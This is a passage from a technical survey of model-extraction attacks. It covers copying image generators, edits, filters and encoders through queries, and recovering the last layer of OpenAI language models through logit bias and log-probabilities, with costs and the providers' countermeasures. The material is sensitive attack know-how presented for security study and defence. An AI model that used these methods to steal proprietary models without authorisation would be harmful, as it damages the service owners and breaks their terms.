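where $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ set the proportions at time $t$. The best possible prediction of the velocity is its average over all the images and noise that could have produced $x_t$. Because training pairs images with noise at random, this average depends only on the distribution of images and on the schedule, $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$. The velocity in turn determines which picture each piece of noise becomes.

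Two perfectly trained models with the same schedule and the same image distribution therefore turn the same noise into the same picture, whatever their architectures. An attacker who trained such a model on a service's images could in principle obtain a mapping copy without seeing any codes. This is consistent with the results in the theory section, because those allow the generator to be any function, whereas the training rule here determines one function for each distribution. GANs have no such rule, so the argument doesn't apply to the GANs that Hu and Pang attacked.

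Real models may fall short of this ideal. The attacker would have to know the schedule and sampling method and, for a latent diffusion model, have the same encoder and decoder. The target's images would also have to match the distribution that its velocity was trained to produce. Many text-to-image services deliberately break that condition by using guidance, which alters the velocity at every step to make images follow the prompt more closely.

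## Experiments: proxies for one attribute, one edit or the encoder

A thief who only wants an ageing filter doesn't need most of a face generator. Copying the relation between latent codes and age, or the edit itself, may be enough. If the service uses an encoder to turn uploaded photographs into codes, that network is another possible target. All three are smaller targets than the whole generator, and some can be copied without seeing a latent code.

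### Adding sliders to a generator that has none

Wang, Yu and Fritz (2020), in *Hijack-GAN*, built controls for generators that only produce random faces. They targeted Progressive GAN and StyleGAN, both trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. They treated each generator as a black box that takes a code $z$ of 512 numbers and returns a picture, so the attack works only if the attacker can choose $z$.

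The attacker sends random codes to the generator and runs a separate, pretrained classifier on the returned pictures. The classifier might label a face as wearing glasses with 97% confidence. The attacker discards the picture and keeps the code with its label. The attacker then trains a small proxy network $P$ on many such pairs to predict the attributes directly from the code.

The proxy runs on the attacker's own machine, so the attacker can differentiate it, which a black box does not allow. Let $J_j$ be the gradient of the proxy's score for attribute $j$ at the current code. It points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. After scaling it to length one, the attacker takes a small step,

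$$z^{(i+1)} = z^{(i)} - \lambda J_j^{(i)},$$

to weaken the attribute, or the same step with a plus sign to strengthen it. The attacker then computes a new gradient at the new code and repeats. InterFaceGAN, by contrast, uses one fixed direction for every face and every step.

Following the gradient alone may change other attributes. To hold these fixed, the attacker looks for the direction $n$ of length one that maximises $J_j^{\top}n$ while keeping $J_k^{\top}n=0$ for every attribute $k$ that should stay the same. This direction is the part of $J_j$ at right angles to the gradients of those attributes, scaled to length one. Suppose the gradient for age is $(3,4)$ and the one for gender is $(1,0)$. A step of length one along the age gradient raises the age score by 5 and the gender score by 0.6. A step along $(0,1)$ raises the age score by 4 and leaves the gender score unchanged. InterFaceGAN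 makes the same kind of correction once, whereas Hijack-GAN repeats it at every step.

A 3-layer proxy was enough for Progressive GAN, but StyleGAN needed 8 layers. The StyleGAN proxy also overfitted unless training randomly switched off a fifth of its units (dropout). Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that attributes are more tangled in StyleGAN's $z$ than in Progressive GAN's.

For each attribute they used 100,000 codes whose faces had it and 100,000 whose faces did not, dropping any picture that the classifier labelled with less than 90% confidence. A rare attribute would take many more queries. If one face in fifty were bald, collecting 100,000 bald faces would take at least 5 million pictures, though the same pictures could serve for other attributes. At the $1.50 per thousand queries that Hu and Pang assumed, 5 million queries would cost $7,500.

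Wang and colleagues compared Hijack-GAN with InterFaceGAN and with a simpler baseline that computes the gradient once, at the starting code, and follows it throughout. On Progressive GAN, all three methods could edit the faces, but Hijack-GAN distorted them less. On StyleGAN, the simple baseline failed to change smiles. Hijack-GAN also changed most attributes faster than InterFaceGAN, especially rare ones such as blond hair and pale skin.

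The table compares the methods on two measures, and lower is better for both. Roughness is the perceptual distance between pictures a tiny step apart along the edit, here measured on StyleGAN with the other attributes held fixed. Prediction error is the gap between the attribute score the method predicts after a step and the score the classifier gives.

| Attribute | Roughness, InterFaceGAN | Roughness, Hijack-GAN | Prediction error, InterFaceGAN | Prediction error, Hijack-GAN |
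|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 80.5 | 57.2 | 2.42 | 2.03 |
| Gender | 81.5 | 71.7 | 3.11 | 2.69 |
| Smile | 92.8 | 78.2 | 1.55 | 2.03 |
| Age | 83.5 | 55.4 | 2.11 | 1.31 |

Smoothness alone is weak evidence that an edit works, since an edit that changes nothing is perfectly smooth. Without the constraint on other attributes, Hijack-GAN and InterFaceGAN produced about equally smooth edits. Hijack-GAN predicted smiles less well than InterFaceGAN, perhaps because discarding the classifier's uncertain cases left its proxy few half-smiles to learn from.

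Both methods made the pictures less realistic. StyleGAN's FID in this set-up was 11.1 without editing, and it rose to 14.9 under Hijack-GAN and 21.5 under InterFaceGAN when other attributes were held fixed.

The same procedure works with any model that can score a picture. Wang and colleagues replaced the classifier with a head-pose estimator and could then turn faces sideways or tilt them up and down. They could not make a head lean towards one shoulder, because the training portraits all had their eyes level. A landmark detector let them move noses and the corners of mouths. The direction that moved the mouth was much closer to the one for smiling (cosine similarity 0.30) than to the one for gender (0.035).

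The proxy gives the attacker control over the target, but the target still has to generate every image. The attacker can work out a 40-step edit offline and send only the final code. However, if the owner closes the attacker's account, the proxy is useless without a mapping copy to run it on.

Withholding the code would have stopped this attack, because the attacker could neither train the proxy nor use it. If the service showed the code but did not let users choose it, the attacker could still train the proxy, because training needs only random codes, but could not submit an edited code. The attacker in the experiment also had a classifier trained on the same portraits as the generators, which a real attacker may lack.

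### Learning an edit from pictures

Other attackers may want to copy an edit so they can use it on any photograph without paying the service. In the linear example of the theory section, one picture before the edit and one after it were enough. With a real generator, the attacker needs many such pairs to train a network that turns the first picture into the second.

Viazovetskyi, Ivashkin and Kashin (2020) trained networks of this kind in *StyleGAN2 Distillation for Feed-forward Image Manipulation*, though not to steal a model. They wanted to edit real photographs with StyleGAN2, but finding the code for each photograph by optimisation was too slow for an app. So they used the generator to make pairs of pictures and trained pix2pixHD, an image-to-image network, on them.

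To build the pairs for changing gender, they first generated random faces and ran a face classifier on them. They averaged the $w$ codes of the confidently male faces and of the confidently female ones, and took the difference $\Delta$ as the edit direction. For each new code $w$ they then generated five pictures, from

$$w-\Delta,\quad w-\tfrac12\Delta,\quad w,\quad w+\tfrac12\Delta,\quad w+\Delta.$$

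The classifier picked one clearly male and one clearly female version of the same person from each set of five. Sets without such a pair were dropped. The age pairs were made in a similar way, by shifting each face two age groups up or down.

They also copied two edits that combine faces. One takes the coarse, middle or fine features of a second face, and the other averages two faces. For each edit they generated 50,000 examples, each with two source pictures and a result, and gave the network both sources as a single input with six colour channels.

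Viazovetskyi and colleagues measured only the gender edit. On FFHQ, the face dataset used to train StyleGAN2, the network's edited photographs had an FID of 14.7 against real faces. Three earlier image-to-image methods that learn from unpaired photographs scored 25.6, 29.7 and 40.2. On CelebA-HQ, which the network had not trained on, it scored 21.3, and the best of the three earlier methods scored 27.3 despite having trained on celebrity faces.

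FID does not measure whether the edited face is still the same person, so a user study also compared the image-to-image network with four ways of editing through StyleGAN's codes. Each comparison had 1,000 questions, and ten people answered each question. When asked which picture best changed the gender while keeping the person, pose and expression, people chose the network's picture over each rival's 70% to 89% of the time. On realism, they preferred the network to three of the four methods, but they chose the fourth method over the network 68% of the time.

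The network was therefore better than its teacher at editing real photographs. Inversion compresses a whole photograph into a code and tends to lose hats, hands and other unusual objects. An image-to-image network can copy the parts it doesn't need to change directly from the input. If a service edits photographs by inversion, a thief's copy could look better than the original. But the comparison used inversion methods from 2019 and 2020, so it may not hold for newer ones.

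The copy also inherited faults from the generator. StyleGAN2's gender direction is slightly entangled with smiling, and the copy learned to add smiles when it made faces female.

This experiment used the generator's weights and codes to make the data, but the network it trained saw only pictures. A thief facing a service with named sliders could collect similar data by moving the gender slider to five positions on each face and keeping the best pair. The thief would not need to find the edit direction, because the service has already found it. At five pictures per face, 50,000 pairs would take 250,000 queries. Withholding the code would not stop this, because the slider supplies the pairs. No measurement shows how well the attack would work on a service that compresses its pictures or adds fresh noise to each one.

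### Stealing a filter

*Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal* attacks three image filters. One turns photographs into Monet paintings, one turns selfies into anime characters, and one enlarges small pictures to four times their width and height. The anime filter belongs to a real web app whose terms forbid reverse engineering, so the researchers rebuilt the filter from its published architecture and training data and attacked their own version.

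The attacker uploads ordinary pictures, saves what the filter returns and trains an image-to-image network on the matched pairs. The target's developer had no such pairs for the two style filters, since no photographs exactly match Monet's paintings, and had to use a harder method that learns from unmatched photographs and paintings.

| | Photograph to Monet | Selfie to anime |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs used to train the target | 6,287 | 3,400 |
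| Photographs available to the attacker | 14,034 | 162,770 |
| FID, copy's output to target's output | 15.4 | 19.7 |
| FID, target's output to real paintings or anime | 49.6 | 56.1 |
| FID, copy's output to real paintings or anime | 54.0 | 69.4 |

The attacker had more photographs than the developer, but photographs of landscapes and faces are easy to find. The copy learned the style even though the attacker had none of the paintings or anime faces that define it.

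The scores in the table come from pictures that neither model had trained on. On the anime filter's own test set, the copy did much worse, with an FID of 106.6 measured against the target's output, but that set has only 100 selfies, far too few for a reliable FID.

For the same selfie, the target and the copy sometimes produce convincing anime faces with quite different features. The enlarging task allows a direct comparison of individual pictures. On benchmark photographs, the copy's output had a structural similarity of 0.76 to the target's (1 means identical) and a signal-to-noise ratio of 20.6 decibels. Measured against the true high-resolution photographs, the target reached 22.6 decibels and the copy 18.1, so the copy worked but was noticeably worse than the target.

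In a user study, 125 people rated 20 results for each style filter on a scale from 1 to 5, half from the target and half from the copy. The average scores for anime were 3.11 and 3.08, a difference that could easily be chance. For Monet they were 3.20 and 2.91, a difference too large to be chance. The researchers had decided beforehand to call two models equivalent if their scores differed by less than about half a point, and both pairs met that criterion. By FID, however, the Monet copy was closer to its target than the anime copy was.

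Half a point is a fairly generous margin. The target scored only about 3 out of 5, so the copy did not have a high standard to match. But a thief who wants to run a competing app needs customers to like the pictures, and on this evidence they would like the anime copy as much as the original.

The attacker did not need all of the data for the anime and Monet copies, which stopped improving at about half and three quarters of their pictures, respectively. With half its pictures, the Monet copy had an FID of 71.4 to real paintings. Training on mirror images as well lowered this to 68.6 without extra queries. The enlarging model had only 2,650 pictures and was still improving after using them all.

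The researchers estimated the cost of their queries at $0.016 per picture, the price OpenAI charged for a much larger image model in January 2023. At that price, the 80,000 queries for the anime filter would cost about $1,250, the 10,000 for Monet about $160, and the 2,700 for enlarging about $50.

Apart from the right to upload a picture, this attack needs less access than any of the five levels in the introduction. It works even though the user never sees a latent code, so withholding the code does not prevent it. The same method should apply to an app that inverts an uploaded photograph and ages it with StyleGAN, because from the outside that app is also a filter. The next section discusses whether anyone trains on the output of closed commercial editors.

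### Copying the encoder

Some services return a code for each picture a user uploads. Copying the encoder is then another regression problem, from pictures to codes, but this time the attacker chooses the inputs.

The experiments on stealing encoders concern a different kind of encoder, which developers train on unlabelled pictures and sell as a source of features. A customer sends pictures of traffic signs, gets back vectors of 512 to 2,048 numbers, and trains a small classifier on them. No generator turns the vectors back into pictures.

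Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, trained a copy to produce the same vector as the target encoder for each picture. They tested the copy by freezing it and training one linear layer on top for a new task. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, used a similar method but tested the copy with a larger classifier. They also attacked Clarifai's paid general-purpose encoder.

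| Attack | Target | Queries | Test task | Accuracy with target | Accuracy with copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziedzic and colleagues | Encoder trained on CIFAR-10 | 9,000 | CIFAR-10 | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| Dziedzic and colleagues | Encoder trained on ImageNet | 250,000 | Clothing | 91.9% | 90.2% |
| Dziedzic and colleagues | Encoder trained on ImageNet | 250,000 | CIFAR-100 | 71.5% | 57.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Google's ImageNet encoder | 64,058 | Traffic signs | 75.3% | 77.0% |
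| Liu and colleagues | OpenAI's CLIP | 113,000 | Traffic signs | 80.5% | 74.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Clarifai's paid service | 5,000 | Traffic signs | 61.0% | 58.2% |

The Clarifai attack cost $16. Training and testing four classifiers through the same service cost $931.60, so the attacker would have recovered the cost of the theft almost immediately. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures, using 592 processors for 432 hours, while the copy took one processor 54 hours. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023), which proposes a defence, describes stealing such encoders as extremely effective.

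How close the copy comes depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs, the ImageNet copy was still 14 points behind after 250,000 queries. It had scored only 35.1% with 50,000, so more queries were still helping.

Dziedzic and colleagues also found that attackers could make a more accurate copy from returned vectors than from labels alone. On CIFAR-10, the copy reached 75.5% accuracy with vectors and 66.9% with labels. The gap was much wider on photographs of house numbers, at 69.6% against 38.1%.

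### From feature encoders to image inversion

These results may not carry over to the encoder in an image editor, for two reasons. The first is a shortcut in StolenEncoder that saves queries. For each picture $x$, Liu and colleagues asked the target for one vector $f_t(x)$ and trained their copy $f_s$ to minimise the average of

$$d\bigl(f_t(x),\,f_s(x)\bigr)+20\,d\bigl(f_t(x),\,f_s(\mathcal A(x))\bigr),$$

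where $d$ is a distance and $\mathcal A(x)$ is the same picture after a random change such as mirroring it or removing its colour. The second term reuses the answer for the original picture. This is safe because the target's own training taught it to ignore such changes.

An encoder for editing must not ignore alterations such as mirroring, because a mirrored face needs a code that generates a mirrored face. An attacker would therefore have to query every altered picture separately. Liu and colleagues also tried this, and it took 252,500 queries instead of 2,500 for the same accuracy on traffic signs, about 79%. With 2,500 queries and no altered pictures, the copy reached 51.5%, well below the 71.4% that an attacker could get by training an encoder on the same pictures without any theft.

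The other reason is that accuracy on a new task does not measure whether the copy returns the same code as the target. In three tests on house numbers, Liu and colleagues' copies beat their targets by 15 to 17 points, which a faithful copy could not have done. Such a copy is good enough for someone who only wants good features, but someone who wants to send the code to a generator needs the code the target would return, because a slightly different one may produce a different face.

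If the target does return accurate codes, however, the attacker may be able to copy the generator as well as the encoder. The code for an uploaded photograph $x$ satisfies $G(\text{code})\approx x$, so each code and photograph form an approximate training example for the generator, with the code as input and the photograph as output. Any error in the inversion becomes an error in the data, unless the service also returns the generator's reconstruction of the face, which can replace the photograph to make the pair exact. None of these papers tests this attack.

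All of these encoder attacks require the attacker to read the codes for pictures they choose, so withholding the codes would stop the attacks in the form tested. An editing app can usually withhold them because its users want a picture back, but a company that sells features has to return the codes because its customers are paying for them.

### Translating codes from an unknown encoder

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in the later paper *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, study an attacker who starts with even less, only a stolen database of codes made by an unknown text encoder. The attacker has no matching texts and cannot query the encoder. The paper's method, vec2vec, learns to translate the codes into those of a public encoder that the attacker can run.

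It relies on the idea that encoders trained for similar purposes arrange texts in similar ways. If two news stories lie close together for one encoder, they probably lie close together for another, so the two clouds of codes should have roughly the same shape. The attacker trains a translator $F_1$ from the unknown codes to the public ones and a second translator $F_2$ back again. A discriminator, as in a GAN, pushes the translated codes to look like genuine ones. A second term in the training loss,

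$$\lVert F_2(F_1(u))-u\rVert^2,$$

makes sure that a code $u$ survives the round trip, and a third preserves the similarities between pairs of codes. The method needs all three. In tests that left out the second or third term, translated codes almost never matched the right text.

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million codes from each of two encoders, with no text in common between the two sets. They then translated new codes and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine codes belonged to the same text. Between encoders built on different base models, it did in 82% to 100% of cases. For one pair of encoders, accuracy was 92% when the attacker had a million codes from the unknown encoder, 81% with 50,000, and 1% with 10,000.

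The matching rate is a better guide here than the cosine similarities the paper also reports. On one pair, a baseline method reached a cosine similarity of 0.85 but got almost no matches right, while vec2vec reached 0.87 and got 95% right.

Results were weaker on text less like the training data, which came from search queries and Wikipedia. On medical records, the matching rate between different base models ranged from 1% to 60%. CLIP, which learned from pictures as well as text, was also difficult to translate. Translating into its codes worked at most 35% of the time, although translating out of them reached 72% for one encoder.

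The main danger is to the people whose texts are in the database. For the best pair of encoders, an existing tool for turning codes back into text revealed information about 80% of a sample of 50 company emails, as judged by another language model. The attacker also gets a rough stand-in for the unknown encoder, because running a new text through the public encoder and then through $F_2$ estimates the code that the unknown encoder would have produced. Jha and colleagues do not present their method as model extraction, and the stand-in is only as good as the translation, but it requires no queries. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), aligns codes with linear transformations instead.

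This method might work on StyleGAN's learned $w$ codes, which may have a shape to match, but it should not work on codes drawn from a Gaussian prior, which look the same after any rotation. An attacker could train a StyleGAN on a service's pictures to get a distribution copy, then try to align its $w$ codes with a stolen set of the target's. If that succeeded, the copy could redraw the faces that users had saved. The alignment would need tens of thousands of codes if a generator's codes behave like those of text encoders, but Jha and colleagues did not test any image generators.

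Withholding the code from users would not prevent this kind of attack, because the service would still store the codes on its server, and vec2vec starts from a stolen database.

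## Observations of deployed services

Almost every target so far was a model that the researchers had trained or downloaded. Clarifai's encoder was an exception, and it returned its codes by design. The best-documented theft of weights from a deployed service involves language models rather than image generators. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used an option that let customers adjust numbers inside the model to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models, for $4 and $12.

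### What a logit bias reveals

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the network condenses the text so far into a hidden vector $h$. The last layer, a matrix $W$, turns this vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wh, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The second formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while hidden vectors usually have a few thousand numbers. The hidden vector resembles an inner-layer latent code that the service withholds, because users influence it through their prompt but cannot read or set it.

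At the start of 2024, OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let developers add a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100, to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Developers used this to ban words or to force the model to choose between "yes" and "no".

An attacker can use the bias to see the other tokens too. Adding a large bias $B$ to four unlikely tokens moves them into the top five, next to the token $R$ that the model would normally have chosen. The bias also changes the sum in the softmax, which shifts all the log-probabilities $y$ by the same unknown amount. Subtracting one from another removes the shift:

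$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B.$$

For example, if a token with a bias of 20 is returned with a log-probability 8 higher than that of $R$, its true logit is 12 lower than that of $R$. Each call reveals four logits, so 25,000 calls reveal the logits of a 100,000-token vocabulary for one prompt. The attacker can learn the logits only relative to $R$, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

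Tighter limits on the API do not necessarily prevent an attacker from recovering logits. Carlini and colleagues considered a service that returns only the top log-probability and allows only a bias of −1. Lowering one token's logit by 1 raises the probabilities of the others. If that token had a probability of 10%, the top token's probability rises by a factor of $1/(1-0.632\times0.1)\approx1.07$, where 0.632 is $1-1/e$. The attacker can calculate the hidden 10% from this rise. This method recovered about 6 bits of each logit, compared with 23 for the four-token method.

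### From outputs to weights

The three-pixel matrix $A$ from the theory section can also serve as the last layer of a toy language model, with three tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. Suppose three prompts produce the hidden vectors $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(3,1)$. The logits are then

$$(2,1,2),\quad (2,-1,0),\quad (6,1,4).$$

The third output is twice the first plus the second. However many prompts the attacker tries, every output will be some combination of the first two, so the hidden vector must have two numbers. With a real model, the attacker collects outputs until each new one is a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent outputs is the model's hidden width. Rounding errors keep real outputs from being exact combinations of one another, so Carlini and colleagues compute the singular values of all the outputs and look for where they suddenly drop.

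The same outputs give the layer itself, with one important limitation. Put the outputs side by side in a matrix $Q$ and the unknown hidden vectors in a matrix $H$, so that $Q=WH$. Factoring $Q$ by singular value decomposition gives a matrix $\tilde W = WG$, where $G$ is some invertible square matrix. In the toy model the first two outputs already do the job:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&-1\\2&0\end{pmatrix} = A\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

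The attacker has the matrix on the left. If they also had the hidden vectors, which are the columns of the matrix on the far right, they could solve for $A$ exactly. Otherwise, every invertible matrix gives a different candidate for $A$, and all the candidates explain the outputs equally well.

This ambiguity is larger than for a linear generator, where the codes follow a known Gaussian and only a rotation is left undetermined. Here the attacker does not know how the hidden vectors are distributed, so $G$ can be any invertible matrix. For a width of 1,024, $G$ has about a million free entries. Carlini and colleagues also prove that no set of queries can determine $W$ completely in a standard transformer, because one can rotate the hidden vectors throughout the network and adjust the other weights to compensate.

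### The attack on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues attacked five production models with OpenAI's permission.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of finding the layer | Error in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | $5\times10^{-4}$ |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | $7\times10^{-4}$ |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | Not attempted |
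| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |

The error is the root-mean-square difference from OpenAI's real weights after choosing the best $G$. In tests on open models, a matrix of random starting weights had an error of about $2\times10^{-2}$, roughly 30 to 40 times as large. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The team then deleted the data from the attack.

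The method also found the width of five of six open models to within one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but was measured at 757. At the model's normal precision, its hidden vectors vary in only 757 directions, and the other 11 appear only at higher precision.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model, it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, about 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it, and no immediate practical consequences of losing the last one. They considered the result important because it was the first theft of precise information from a deployed transformer. In a blog post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, they admit that they too had dismissed model extraction as impractical.

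The attack probably does not carry over to an image generator's last layer. It works on a language model because the last layer expands perhaps 4,000 numbers to 100,000, which confines the outputs to a small part of the available space. Image generators typically do the opposite, reducing many channels at each pixel to three colours. The pixels then need not satisfy any such constraint, so counting independent pictures would not reveal the number of channels. But image generators share the broader risk that a seemingly harmless control can expose numbers the service meant to hide.

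### A second discovery and the output signature

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from the model. The singular values of these outputs dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. The researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and about 500 corrupted outputs would have been enough to inflate the count. OpenAI has not published the width, so their guess remains unconfirmed.

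OpenAI's API complicated the researchers' attack by giving slightly different answers to the same query. They assumed that several copies of the model were running on different hardware and producing a few distinct answers. To tell which copy had answered, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased and measured the gap between their log-probabilities. Biasing other tokens does not change this gap, so it identifies the copy. The inconsistency raised the estimated number of calls per full output from 25,000 to 133,000, but did not stop the attack.

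The thin slice of output space that a model can reach also acts as a signature. The team compared an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia 70M, a small open model, with the slices of that checkpoint and others, and the output fitted only the slice of the checkpoint that produced it. But anyone who has extracted a model's slice can easily forge its signature by making up an output that lies inside the slice.

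*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025), from the same team, studies a stricter constraint. Most language models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, so it always lies on a sphere. The last layer stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and every output of the model lies on its surface. Knowing the ellipsoid reduces the ambiguity in the last layer from any invertible matrix to a rotation. The covariance of the pictures revealed the same information in the three-pixel example.

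An attacker needs about $d$ outputs to find the slice, where $d$ is the number of entries in the hidden vector, but about $d^2/2$ to find the ellipsoid. After collecting about $d$ full outputs, the attacker needs only about $d$ logits from each further one, but the total number of logits still grows roughly as $d^3$. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost using OpenAI's September 2025 prices.

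| Model | Assumed width | Outputs needed | Cost of the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The GPT-3.5 estimate uses the upper limit from the 2024 study. If the width is 4,096, the estimate falls to about $103,000, because the cost grows with the cube of the width.

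Computation may be a bigger obstacle than money. Fitting the ellipsoid takes time proportional to $d^6$, where $d$ is the model's width, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. It also requires storing on the order of $d^4$ numbers, which would fill about two petabytes for a width of 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipsoid accurately for a model of width 64. They extrapolated a running time of thousands of years for a 70-billion-parameter model from tests with at most 256 dimensions, and they warn readers not to take that number too seriously. They could not rule out a faster fitting method, which could make larger models practical to attack.

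### What the providers changed

Both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities its API returns. Users noticed this change before the paper came out. One developer, in the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, dated it to 3 March 2024, and another, in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dated it to about 4 March.

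A slower attack remains possible because the bias still affected which token the model chose. With randomness turned off, the model always returns the token with the highest logit. The attacker raises the bias on an unlikely token until the model returns it, and the bias required equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest one. By searching for many tokens at once, Carlini and colleagues recovered 18 bits of each logit with an average of 3.7 calls per logit. The earlier attack took a quarter of a call per logit, so the slower one needs about 15 times as many.

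The attack is expensive but not prohibitively so, and it becomes cheaper once someone has found the subspace that the model's outputs occupy. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that an attacker who knows this subspace needs only about as many logits as the model's hidden width to compute the remaining tens of thousands. One attacker could publish the subspace for everyone to use.

Carlini and colleagues also suggested replacing the logit bias with a list of banned tokens. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, found that such a list also leaks information about the model. The attacker asks for the next token, bans it, and repeats this until every token is banned. This gives the ranking of all the tokens, but not their probabilities. Tokens whose ranks rise and fall together across many prompts tend to have similar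 rows in $W$, and the team used these correlations to reconstruct an approximate last layer for Pythia 70M.

This would be laborious on a real service. A full ranking of Pythia's 50,304 tokens takes about one call per token, so collecting the 65,536 rankings used in one of the reconstructions would take about 3.3 billion calls. Partial rankings help little, because the reconstruction was closer to the real layer than a sibling model's layer was only when the rankings covered about 16,000 tokens. If a service let users ban at most 300 tokens, as OpenAI's logit bias did in 2024, the attacker would see only the top 301.

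### What was still open in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's help page still documented the logit bias and its range of −100 to 100. A user in *Can We Detect When Logit Bias Affects Output?* used it to block the word "Engine" and got "Whispers of the Wrench Wizard" instead of "Whispers of the Engine Guru". In September 2026, OpenAI's technical reference still listed log-probabilities as an option.

Not every model supports log-probabilities. According to the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI has never offered them for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. An error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* confirms that the API rejects such requests. But a developer writing in *GPT-5.1/5.2* got log-probabilities from both models after switching reasoning off. These are individual users' reports about the GPT-5 family, and OpenAI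 may treat its newer models differently.

Log-probabilities alone are not enough for the attack. Suppose the API returns 20 of them per prompt and the bias does not affect them. Each new prompt gives the attacker 20 numbers but also adds a new hidden vector with thousands of unknowns, so more prompts never provide enough information to solve for them all. The attacker might get around this by using the bias to force the model to output an unlikely token and then reading that token's true log-probability. A user in the *Logprobs deprecated* thread believes that OpenAI hides the value when the chosen token is not among the top 20, which would block this method too.

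The faster version of the attack therefore appears to no longer work on OpenAI's models, while the slow version should still work in principle on any model that accepts a logit bias and lets users turn off randomness. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI's API still allowed users to find any token's log-probability by such workarounds, and that no other major provider offered log-probabilities. The second claim may be too strong, since Zhang, Rando and colleagues obtained them from Google's Gemini 2.0 in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. The Gemini API did lack a logit bias, and in *We need a logit_bias parameter*, a developer moving from OpenAI asked Google to add one.

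The 20 log-probabilities from a single call can reveal the numerical precision in which a model computed its logits. Computer number formats leave gaps between the values they can store. In BF16, for instance, values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. The softmax shifts all the logits by the same amount, so Zhang and colleagues searched for a shift that would put all 20 back on permitted values. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 computed logits in 32-bit precision, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. An attacker can learn from this how precise the recovered logits can be, but not what the weights are.

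Log-probabilities can also leak information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20 logits were enough to predict, better than chance, details of the input that the user's question did not ask about. A provider may therefore have reasons to restrict log-probabilities besides preventing model theft.

### Interfaces that expose activations

OpenAI's API never showed the hidden vector. If it had, the attacker would know $H$ as well as $Q$, and could recover the last layer without the unknown matrix $G$. This would take at most as many prompts as the width of the hidden vector.

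Some research services do show such vectors. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents a software library and a remote computing service, funded by the US National Science Foundation, for studying the internals of large models. Model extraction isn't a concern here because the models are open-weight, so anyone can download the weights. The paper does warn of misuse, because people who understand a model's internals may find ways to exploit its weaknesses.

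The same access would be a serious concern if a company offered it for a closed model, because an attacker who can read the vectors entering and leaving each layer has separate training data for every layer. The attacker could copy the layers one at a time, so depth, one of the main obstacles to exact weight recovery, would no longer matter much. Exact methods would still work poorly on the parts of a transformer that are not piecewise linear, such as attention and normalisation, but ordinary regression does not require piecewise linearity.

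Feature steering, the language-model counterpart of the age slider, gives users less access to the hidden representation. Users can strengthen or weaken a named feature, such as formality, and the service adds $\alpha v$ to a hidden vector, where $\alpha$ is the slider position and $v$ is a direction the service has chosen. If the service added this vector just before the last layer, whose weight matrix is $W$, and returned full logits, moving the slider would change the logits by $\alpha Wv$. If the service also published the directions of enough sliders, an attacker could solve for all of $W$. If the directions stayed secret, the sliders would reveal nothing about $W$ beyond what ordinary outputs already reveal. A service that steers a middle layer and returns only text reveals much less, and if the model is open-weight, only the directions might still need protection.

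The risk to an image service that accepts a seed also depends on whether its model is public. If the service runs an unmodified open model, a thief can download it. If the company has privately fine-tuned an open model, the thief may know enough about the noise to turn each seed into a latent code, and could start the copy from the public model. This may be the most realistic setting for an attack that uses code-image pairs, but the experiments on image generators described above do not test it. The survey of free accounts in *CLUES* measured how many pictures each service would return, but did not check whether users could choose the noise.

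### Leaks as a tool for auditors

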